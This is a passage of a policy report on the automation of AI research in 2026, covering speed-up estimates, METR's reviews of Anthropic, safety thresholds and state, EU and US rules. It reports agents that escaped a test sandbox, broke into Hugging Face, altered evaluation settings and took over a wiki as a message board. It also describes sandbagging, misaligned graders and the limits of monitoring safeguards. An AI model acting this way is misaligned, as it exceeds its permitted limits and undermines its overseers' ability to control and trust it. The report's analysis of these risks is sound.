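Cotra notes that her estimate agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models speed them up about 12 times. Earlier reports were much lower. The median speed-up in the March 2026 poll of 130 research staff was 4 times. A forum thread (wunan) cites an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of the company's AI tools reported a median of 2 and a mean of over 3. Better models probably explain some of the rise, but the questions and respondents varied between reports.

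In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what the fourfold figure means or how confident the company is in it.

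Data on code provide only a partial check. In a personal analysis for METR, Thomas Kwa concluded from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with him. METR's survey of AI use tried to get beyond impressions by also asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up their AI tools, and how much they actually spend on them. The first question is hypothetical, but people answering it at least have to weigh AI's benefits against money.

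The reported speed-ups, though large, may also be too small to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop was a productivity gain of about 15% for each point on Epoch's index. Suppose productivity at Anthropic did rise from 4 to 12 times the level without AI between March and October 2026. At 29 points a year, capabilities would have risen by about 17 points in those seven months. Tripling productivity over 17 points is a gain of only 6 or 7% per point, less than half the threshold. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index and Epoch's are not directly comparable and neither speed-up figure is reliable.

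Cotra is more concerned about compounding. She writes that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

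### What outsiders still cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

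That judgement has some safeguards. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

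Anthropic also cancelled a planned check partway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had intended to examine how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. In September, Anthropic had named this allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development, and published a snapshot of its own. Without the check, outsiders have only the company's account of how much computing power goes to safety.

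Public wording can also hide what a company believes. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In a confidential version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

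By December 2026, the most informative of CSET's indicators were the measured pace of progress, the tasks that companies delegate to AI, and the gap between internal and released models. Staff agreed that AI was helping, but their estimates of how much it helped ranged from 2 to 12 times. The spending and hiring indicators were much less informative.

| Indicator | What became public | What outsiders still lack |
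|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Anthropic's snapshot of its computing power, and OpenAI's data on the use of agents | The split between experiments designed by people and by AI |
| Hiring | Rough estimates of staff numbers | Whether AI has changed which roles companies fill |
| Delegated tasks | OpenAI's success rates, and Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26% of its research | The share of major improvements that came from AI |
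| New human tasks | Scattered accounts, such as the backlog in code review | Records of how researchers' time changes from one model to the next |
| Internal-release gap | Index scores for some unreleased Anthropic models | Which models these are |
| Pace of progress | METR's estimates, and loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress |
| Researchers' impressions | Averages and informal reports | Most details of how Anthropic ran its surveys |

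Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the best evidence while saying that AI may soon double its pace of progress. Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. Describing the methods behind a compute multiplier could help a competitor copy them, but a single yearly figure for algorithmic progress would reveal much less. Toner and colleagues marked this indicator as both valuable and easy to collect. Anthropic seems to have collected it easily, since METR saw the company's estimates, but they are still not public.

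## The risks inside AI companies and the safeguards against them

People who cannot see how fast a company's research is moving also have trouble judging how dangerous that research is. Toner and colleagues write that automating AI research could increase AI's risks to society because people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to respond to new capabilities. The workshop discussion supported both ideas, which come from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) by Joshua Clymer and colleagues.

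### Less oversight and less time

People would probably lose oversight gradually as AI does more of the research. In principle they could still check everything, but Toner and colleagues point out that researchers already struggle to fully understand the outputs of today's models. Highly automated research would also produce fewer records that people can follow, and its faster pace would leave less time to read them.

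Suppose an agent designs, tests and installs the filter for near-duplicate pages, and the researcher sees only a summary with a better score. She may not learn that the filter also deleted most of the text in several smaller languages until users find that the new model gives dangerous advice in them. One such mistake is easy to fix, but a company may make thousands of changes to a model, and the fewer of them its researchers follow, the harder it is to prevent harm. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in a stock-market filing, writing that some of its processes may become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

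Lack of time can cause harm even if researchers understand their work perfectly, because people have to notice a new capability, understand it and act before it does damage. Suppose a company needs 12 months to make its models much better at hacking, and software makers and governments need nine months to prepare. If research goes twice as fast, the models arrive after six months, and the preparations finish three months late instead of three months early. Besides cyberattacks, Toner and colleagues mention easier development of biological weapons and more diffuse effects on jobs and on people's relationships with AI.

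The two problems need different remedies. Better tools for checking AI's work would help researchers keep up with it but would not give governments more time. Slowing the research would give everyone more time but would not guarantee that a company understands the process.

### Competition

Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. A company that spends a month reviewing its agents' work falls a month behind a rival that skips the review. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a more drastic version of this choice, in which two parties must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. He argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

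A simple game with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose leading alone is worth 100 to a company, sharing the lead is worth 50, and falling behind is worth nothing. If one company starts, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs both companies L. If both start, the chance is 15%. The expected value for a company is then:

- 50 if both wait
- 0.9 × 100 − 0.1L = 90 − 0.1L if it starts alone
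- −0.1L if only its rival starts
- 0.85 × 50 − 0.15L = 42.5 − 0.15L if both start

Its best choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

| Cost of a catastrophe (L) | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 400 | Start | Start |
| Between 400 and 850 | Wait | Start |
| Above 850 | Wait | Wait |

In the first row, both companies start, although both would do better if neither did. In the middle row, each company waits only if it believes the other is waiting, so reliable information about a rival could prevent a race. Even a company in the last row cannot protect itself by waiting if its rival is less worried and starts.

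Reliable information may be hard to get. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to 龙, in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, Anthropic also acknowledged that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued during a pause might take the lead. Critics see such warnings as an attempt to use regulation against Anthropic's competitors. That is a good reason to want independent evidence, but the point about secrecy holds whatever Anthropic's motives, and it applies to Anthropic too.

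### From one model to the next

Several people at the workshop emphasised the more speculative danger that advanced AI systems might pursue misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers do not want. Such goals could arise by accident in training, or a malicious person could train them into a model. With little human oversight, AI agents might use the research process to advance those goals.

AI models already filter training data, build practice environments and grade other models' answers. A model with a misaligned goal could keep examples that favour the goal, or give higher grades to answers that reflect it. Training would then strengthen the same tendency in the next model, which would help to train the one after that. A grader that prefers flattering answers would also pass on its preference, even without planning to.

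Small changes to a model's training can have broad effects on its behavior. Toner and colleagues cite *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. The researchers chose the harmful data on purpose, so the experiment does not show that a model would choose such data or that a company would fail to notice.

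Faster research would make this danger worse by producing more generations of models each year. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a misaligned goal that the company's checks miss. With two generations a year, the chance of at least one such failure within the year is about 10% (1 − 0.95²). With six generations it is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The calculation assumes that the generations are independent and that the chance stays at 5%, which is too optimistic if a misaligned model helps check its successor and too pessimistic if the checks improve each time.

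### Acceleration in secret

The two routes combine in a scenario that Toner and colleagues call strategic surprise. If a company keeps its best models to itself, each one speeds up the research that produces the next, while the public sees only older models. When the company's systems start to operate outside it, they may be far more capable than anyone had prepared for.

If research went ten times as fast, a six-month delay between internal use and release would hide five years of progress at the old pace. Companies can also get more out of the same model. Peter Wildeford, who co-wrote the CSET report, estimates in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that companies run their AI systems with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. His figure is informal, but it suggests that comparing internal and released models understates the gap between what companies and the public can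 do with them.

Employees may be surprised too. In its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, Zinner reports. If a company with full access to its own data can miss an acceleration, outsiders with a few public benchmark scores could easily miss one.

Some leading AI researchers fear that extremely advanced systems could bring "an irreversible loss of human control", a phrase Toner and colleagues quote from a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in *Science*. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely such outcomes were and how they compared with AI's other risks. Strategic surprise could do serious harm even without such a loss of control. It would also give the leading companies much more power relative to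 governments and everyone else.

### The sceptics' reply and the July incident

Sceptics can answer that AI systems are tools that someone has to direct. In the Amdahl's law and expanding-pie models, people stay closely involved because research cannot advance without them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. If people set the goals, buy the chips and decide which changes count as improvements, it may be more accurate to say that a company is using its product to improve that product.

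Descriptions of current work partly support this view. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. According to the employee, AI systems run the experiments, but people direct them.

However, directing research takes much less knowledge than overseeing it. A manager can ask for a cheaper model in one sentence, then approve the result without knowing how the agents achieved it. The sceptics' argument therefore gives better reason to expect that people will keep giving instructions than that they will understand or control what the agents do.

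An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated, and its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Some agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*.

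Moody (2026) objects to calling such agents "rogue", because the word makes software sound like a person and obscures the real issues. He counts three major incidents by early September in which agents escaped isolated environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. He writes that the company seems to have known about this many months before the public did.

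The July incident partly supports the sceptics, because the agents were pursuing a task that people had given them and nothing in METR's conclusion suggests they had an ambition of their own. But they still exceeded their limits. Agents that do AI research have access to code, chips and the tests that decide whether a new model is good enough, so similar behaviour there could distort both the research and the safety checks. The incident is weaker evidence of how often this would happen, since a hacking evaluation gives agents unusual reasons and abilities to break into computers.

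### Safeguards for internal use

A company that waits until just before release to test a model thoroughly may already have been using it internally for months. Toner and colleagues therefore call risk management crucial for internal deployment, especially when models are used for AI research. They want companies to develop best practices that explicitly cover such use, put them into effect and accept oversight.

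Anthropic also regards internal use as the larger danger in one important respect. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely through customers' use than through its own. The report covers several safeguards:

- **Review before internal use.** Anthropic assesses a model before its staff start to use it.
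- **Monitoring.** Automated systems examine records of what models did, including during training and evaluation.
- **Blocking.** Sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, limit what agents can reach, and classifiers stop some actions before they happen.
- **Code review.** Reviewers examine proposed changes before the company adopts them.
- **Security for model weights.** These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it elsewhere.

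Monitoring after the fact can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour, but it cannot undo the copying of a model. Blocking actions in advance can prevent the copying, though each extra barrier slows the agents that make internal use worthwhile. Code review depends on reviewers' time, which was already scarce at Anthropic by mid-2026.

"Diffuse sandbagging", Anthropic's term for a model deliberately doing slightly poor work across many tasks, is especially hard for any of these safeguards to detect. If a model did this only in safety research, each result would look like an ordinary disappointment, while research on capabilities continued at full speed. Anthropic thinks it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from such behaviour, but it also lists reasons its overall assessment could be wrong. For example, models might be better at hiding their abilities than it believes, or might recognise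 more often that they are being tested.

Anthropic included Claude's review of its risk assessment. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person and may find mistakes that people miss. But Claude is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer because it is also the subject of the assessment.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined in particular the possibility of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered only one month, so a company that later changes its agents' permissions or adopts a new model needs another assessment.

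### Three companies' thresholds

AI companies use safety frameworks to try to decide in advance when they must strengthen their safeguards. A framework names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it. The company assesses its models against that threshold and takes additional measures if a model crosses it. Toner and colleagues note that several frameworks already include automated AI research among these capabilities, but describe the frameworks as nascent.

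Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. As Zinner explains, Anthropic could meet the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, which it defines as making "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" under baseline conditions.

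For the second route, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. According to the policy, doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity.

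OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar pairs of thresholds. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold based on pace | Threshold based on what AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the baseline rate | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
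| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Work as a superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | Do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost |

OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The fivefold speed-up at its "Critical" level is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. If AI had tripled a company's pace of progress, the company would have passed Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for pace, but not OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

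The baseline matters as much as the multiple. On the index that METR used, Anthropic's capabilities had earlier grown by about 15 points a year, so doubling that pace would mean about 30 points a year. The recent trend was about 29. But if the fastest extended progress without AI's help had been 18 points a year, the company would need 36. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a company has crossed its threshold or is still well below it.

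According to the forecasting service FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing a threshold by late 2027 at about 30%.

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's case

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models' risks are acceptable, and METR has twice reviewed the part on automated research. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's first review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), found this conclusion inadequately supported.

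Besides the weaknesses in the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A model could make progress dangerously fast without replacing every researcher. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

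This agreement was weaker than it may sound, since the outsiders' reassuring evidence came partly from people using the model after Anthropic released it. There are no public reports on a model that exists only inside the company, so it is much harder to make up for a poorly supported argument.

Anthropic's August report again rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about it on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

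In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by that date. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, even though it was considered "plausible" that it had. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in November that the company had crossed it. She based this on METR's later finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, so her conclusion does not contradict the researchers' view about July.

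### Anthropic's position

In documentation released on 9 November, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The next day, in an updated stock-market filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on the performance of current models.

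The statements are consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction. A company also has good reason to strengthen its safeguards when it expects an acceleration. If it waits for better benchmark scores to confirm one, it will always act late, because the research behind those scores is already months old.

But outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can check a score. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material it prevented METR from publishing. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

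Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, at a target valuation that Salvaggio puts at $1.4 trillion, and this gave it conflicting incentives. Rapid progress attracts investors, but a company that hides a known risk from them can be sued, which encourages it to disclose more. Neither incentive is evidence of whether the decision was correct.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between its February and August reports, and produced three new versions of the overall policy in the ten weeks to 8 July. A revision may correct a badly designed threshold, and METR's May review had given Anthropic reasons to pay more attention to partial automation. Still, a company that writes, interprets and revises its own threshold can make it easier to satisfy when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz's assessment in *Anthropic Risk Report*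 is fairly favourable. He credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of alarming information, provided it has not left out the worst.

### Drawing the line by how a company uses AI

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations of it call for stronger safeguards. Her article is the first in a series from an initiative at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit, on governing models capable of recursive self-improvement.

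A threshold based on configuration would depend on how a company arranges the work. Two companies could have the same model but use it differently. In one, the model suggests experiments and researchers approve each of them. In the other, the model chooses the experiments, trains its successor and grades the result. The second company needs stronger safeguards even if both progress at the same speed, because a mistake or a misaligned goal can pass through the whole process without anyone seeing it.

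Such a threshold could work earlier than one based on pace, because a company knows what permissions its agents have today but may need months of data to detect a doubling in pace. Its weakness is that human approval can become a formality. A researcher who approves 500 experiments a day is still technically part of the process. The threshold would therefore have to account for whether people have the time and knowledge to reject a bad experiment. A company could also combine it with a threshold for pace to catch accelerations that occur while people still approve every step.

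### What crossing the threshold changes

At this stage, Anthropic's policy calls for "eyes on everything". The company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment, including by examining their internal workings. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined.

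These measures address the loss of oversight much more directly than the loss of time. Better records would help Anthropic's staff understand what their agents had done, but they would not slow the research. Zinner notes that the policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This matches the middle row of the game above, where a company will wait only if its rivals do.

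Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic went somewhat further on its own on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay is six weeks and is mainly meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

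Delaying a new model's release gives the company more time to protect the public from it, but staff can still use it for research. If they do, the gap between internal and public models grows, and outsiders have less experience with models like the ones inside the company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers holding it back, by choice or because they are forced to, if they see signs of trouble. Anthropic has not yet settled what holding back the research itself would involve. In a roadmap of 19 October, it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

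## What governments could require and prepare

Governments could impose duties that companies cannot revise, unlike the safety frameworks companies write for themselves. But participants in the CSET workshop were too unsure about the future of automation to agree on strong recommendations. They were most interested in transparency. Toner and colleagues reason that better evidence is a valuable goal in itself while experts disagree about how fast automation will progress. People outside the companies currently depend heavily on what the companies choose to release.

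These releases are patchy. Companies have little incentive to put staff time into collecting the data, and many of the proposed indicators are harder to measure than a coding score. Some data, such as how a company uses its models in its own research, are commercially sensitive. Companies may also publish selectively to attract investors. Anthropic published its estimate that Claude led 26% of its research about two months before its shares were due to start trading. The timing doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is a good reason to require companies to disclose some figures.

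### Options for disclosure

A government that wants these indicators has to decide whether to request or require them, and whether they should go only to officials or also to the public. The table gives an example of each combination. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models, and SB 53 is a California law described below.

| | To the government | To the public |
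|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Technical partnerships between companies and CAISI | OpenAI's figures on how its researchers use agents |
| Mandatory | Summaries of risk assessments under SB 53 | Safety frameworks under SB 53 |

Toner and colleagues suggest that a government could use two tiers of reporting, with detailed and sensitive information going to officials and more general reports to the public. Officials could then read the kind of evidence that METR found most useful at Anthropic. Salvaggio notes that the company redacted that evidence. The public would still have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence, but officials with legal powers would depend less on a company's goodwill than METR does.

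The United States may not need a new law for this. Toner and colleagues mention that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, could be used to compel private reports. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on very large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president can introduce a disclosure rule quickly by executive order, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly.

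### The warning about strict rules

Some participants with government experience praised frontier companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more cautious about sharing, for example by giving their lawyers more say. An engineer who would otherwise tell an official that a new model has halved the time needed to fix a training run might have to ask the legal department first.

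Legal requirements can also go out of date. Suppose a law passed in January 2026 had required companies to publish their models' time horizons on METR's tasks. By the summer, companies would have been publishing figures that METR itself considered unreliable.

Events in 2026 are only a partial test of the warning. SB 53 came into force in January, and companies published more about automation during the year. OpenAI released two sets of measurements, both OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The law evidently did not stop voluntary publication, but it does not require figures on automation, so lawyers had little reason to guard them. The warning also concerns private conversations with officials, and outsiders cannot tell whether those have become less frank.

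Securities law is a closer comparison because it already penalises companies for hiding risks from investors. It probably encouraged the warnings about acceleration in Anthropic's stock-market filings, but those warnings were cautiously worded and gave no figures for the expected acceleration. Strict rules may therefore lead companies to make more disclosures but reveal less in each one.

Toner and colleagues recommend softer methods where possible, such as informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships. These methods can change as researchers learn what is worth measuring. But a company can refuse to take part when the information matters most, as Anthropic did when it cancelled METR's planned check on how the company divided its computing power.

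### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days.

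A company could do all this without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. The think tank IFP concluded in August 2026 that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research. It also found that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident, in which its agents broke into other companies' systems.

Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape that meets neither condition can still be an important warning about automated research.

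New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days for reporting, and the difference would matter more if research accelerated. At ten times today's pace, developers could make five months' worth of progress before a report was due in California, compared with one month's worth in New York.

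Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can compare what a company says about its internal safeguards with what it does. This is an important advance on a summary written by the company. But the audits don't start until 2028, the year by which leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation.

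### The EU's rules and the White House accord

The European Union's rules come closest to addressing automated research by name. The AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes a way to meet those duties. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when they look for large-scale risks. Companies report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office, so the results may help regulators without reaching the public.

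The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. That month, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is less clear whether these powers extend to research inside the companies. Toner and colleagues note that the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* said that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption also covers model testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month.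 These cases could show how far the Act applies to research inside companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November, so the accord is not limited to extremely advanced systems. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

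If both deadlines are met, the companies will hire auditors a month before the auditors have common standards to apply. The accord could still be useful sooner than the Illinois law, because its auditors could start work a year or more earlier. The accord's main weakness is that the companies' commitments are voluntary.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duty related to internal use | CSET indicators covered |
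|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published framework, private risk summaries, incident reports | None |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Enforceable since August | Risk assessment that considers automated AI research | Some capability tests, reported privately |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts in January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Starts in January 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 | None by name |
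| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams, outside auditors, minimum controls | None in its announced terms |

None of these measures requires a company to publish its pace of progress, the share of research it delegates to AI, or the gap between its internal and released models. In January, CSET's report made much the same criticism of SB 53 and the EU code. Later laws added audits and faster incident reports, which concern safeguards and accidents, but they leave it almost entirely to companies to measure automation.

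### Whistleblowers

If companies do not have to report an acceleration, employees may be the only people who can reveal one. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct. Automating research very quickly is not illegal, so an employee who raised concerns about it could be fired. The report therefore suggests protections designed for frontier AI companies, such as those in SB 53.

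SB 53 protects some warnings about legal conduct. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary researcher who learns that her company's pace of progress has tripled, and that managers plan to keep this secret, may not be covered. The speed alone also may not count as the kind of danger the law requires.

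Broader protection conflicts with a company's legitimate interest in keeping its methods from competitors. A law could reduce this conflict by protecting reports to a government office more strongly than reports to the press. It would also help if the office had staff who could judge whether a technical warning was serious.

IFP supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would extend protection beyond California, but it would cover someone reporting a secret acceleration only if that acceleration counted as one of those dangers.

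### Proposals for more disclosure

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of later recommendations. Its 23 proposals are meant to be worthwhile even if automation turns out to matter little. They build on CSET's indicators and add several more, such as having companies break their progress down into the contributions of initial training, reinforcement learning, better algorithms, better data and other factors.

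IFP wants companies to make most of this information public, but does not want the law to require it. It argues that frontier companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts, so publishing them would give away little. It thinks the public interest in facts about particular companies outweighs commercial concerns, except for some recent breakthroughs. It also points out that the industry used to be more open. In 2020, OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design, training and data.

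These are good arguments for disclosure, but they do little to explain why companies would start disclosing. IFP proposes that employees press their managers and that industry bodies set new norms. Competition was probably one reason the old norms disappeared, and it is much stronger now.

IFP would limit legal requirements to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. Two bills in Congress would cover some of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would make some forms of automation reportable in themselves. It would cover an internal model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially accelerate or automate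 AI research.

The word "unprompted" could exclude most of the automated research that matters, because when Claude leads a research task at Anthropic, a person has normally asked for it. A model could therefore do nearly all of a company's research on instruction without triggering this part of the bill. A much weaker model might trigger it by starting an experiment without being asked.

OpenAI goes further than IFP on indicators. In its September account of its own automation, it wrote that it and other companies should be "required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would also suit OpenAI, which already publishes such figures, because its competitors would have to reveal theirs. The argument is no weaker for that, since companies that would hesitate to publish alone may be willing to do so if their rivals must.

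The difficulty is deciding what companies should track. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, and another company might not. If each company chose its own definitions, nobody could compare their figures. Two tools from Epoch AI offer a partial solution. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch's list of research activities, and Anthropic graded the autonomy of Claude's work on Epoch's scale. A government could require all companies to use both the list and the scale, so that each reported how much autonomy AI had in, say, designing experiments or analysing results.

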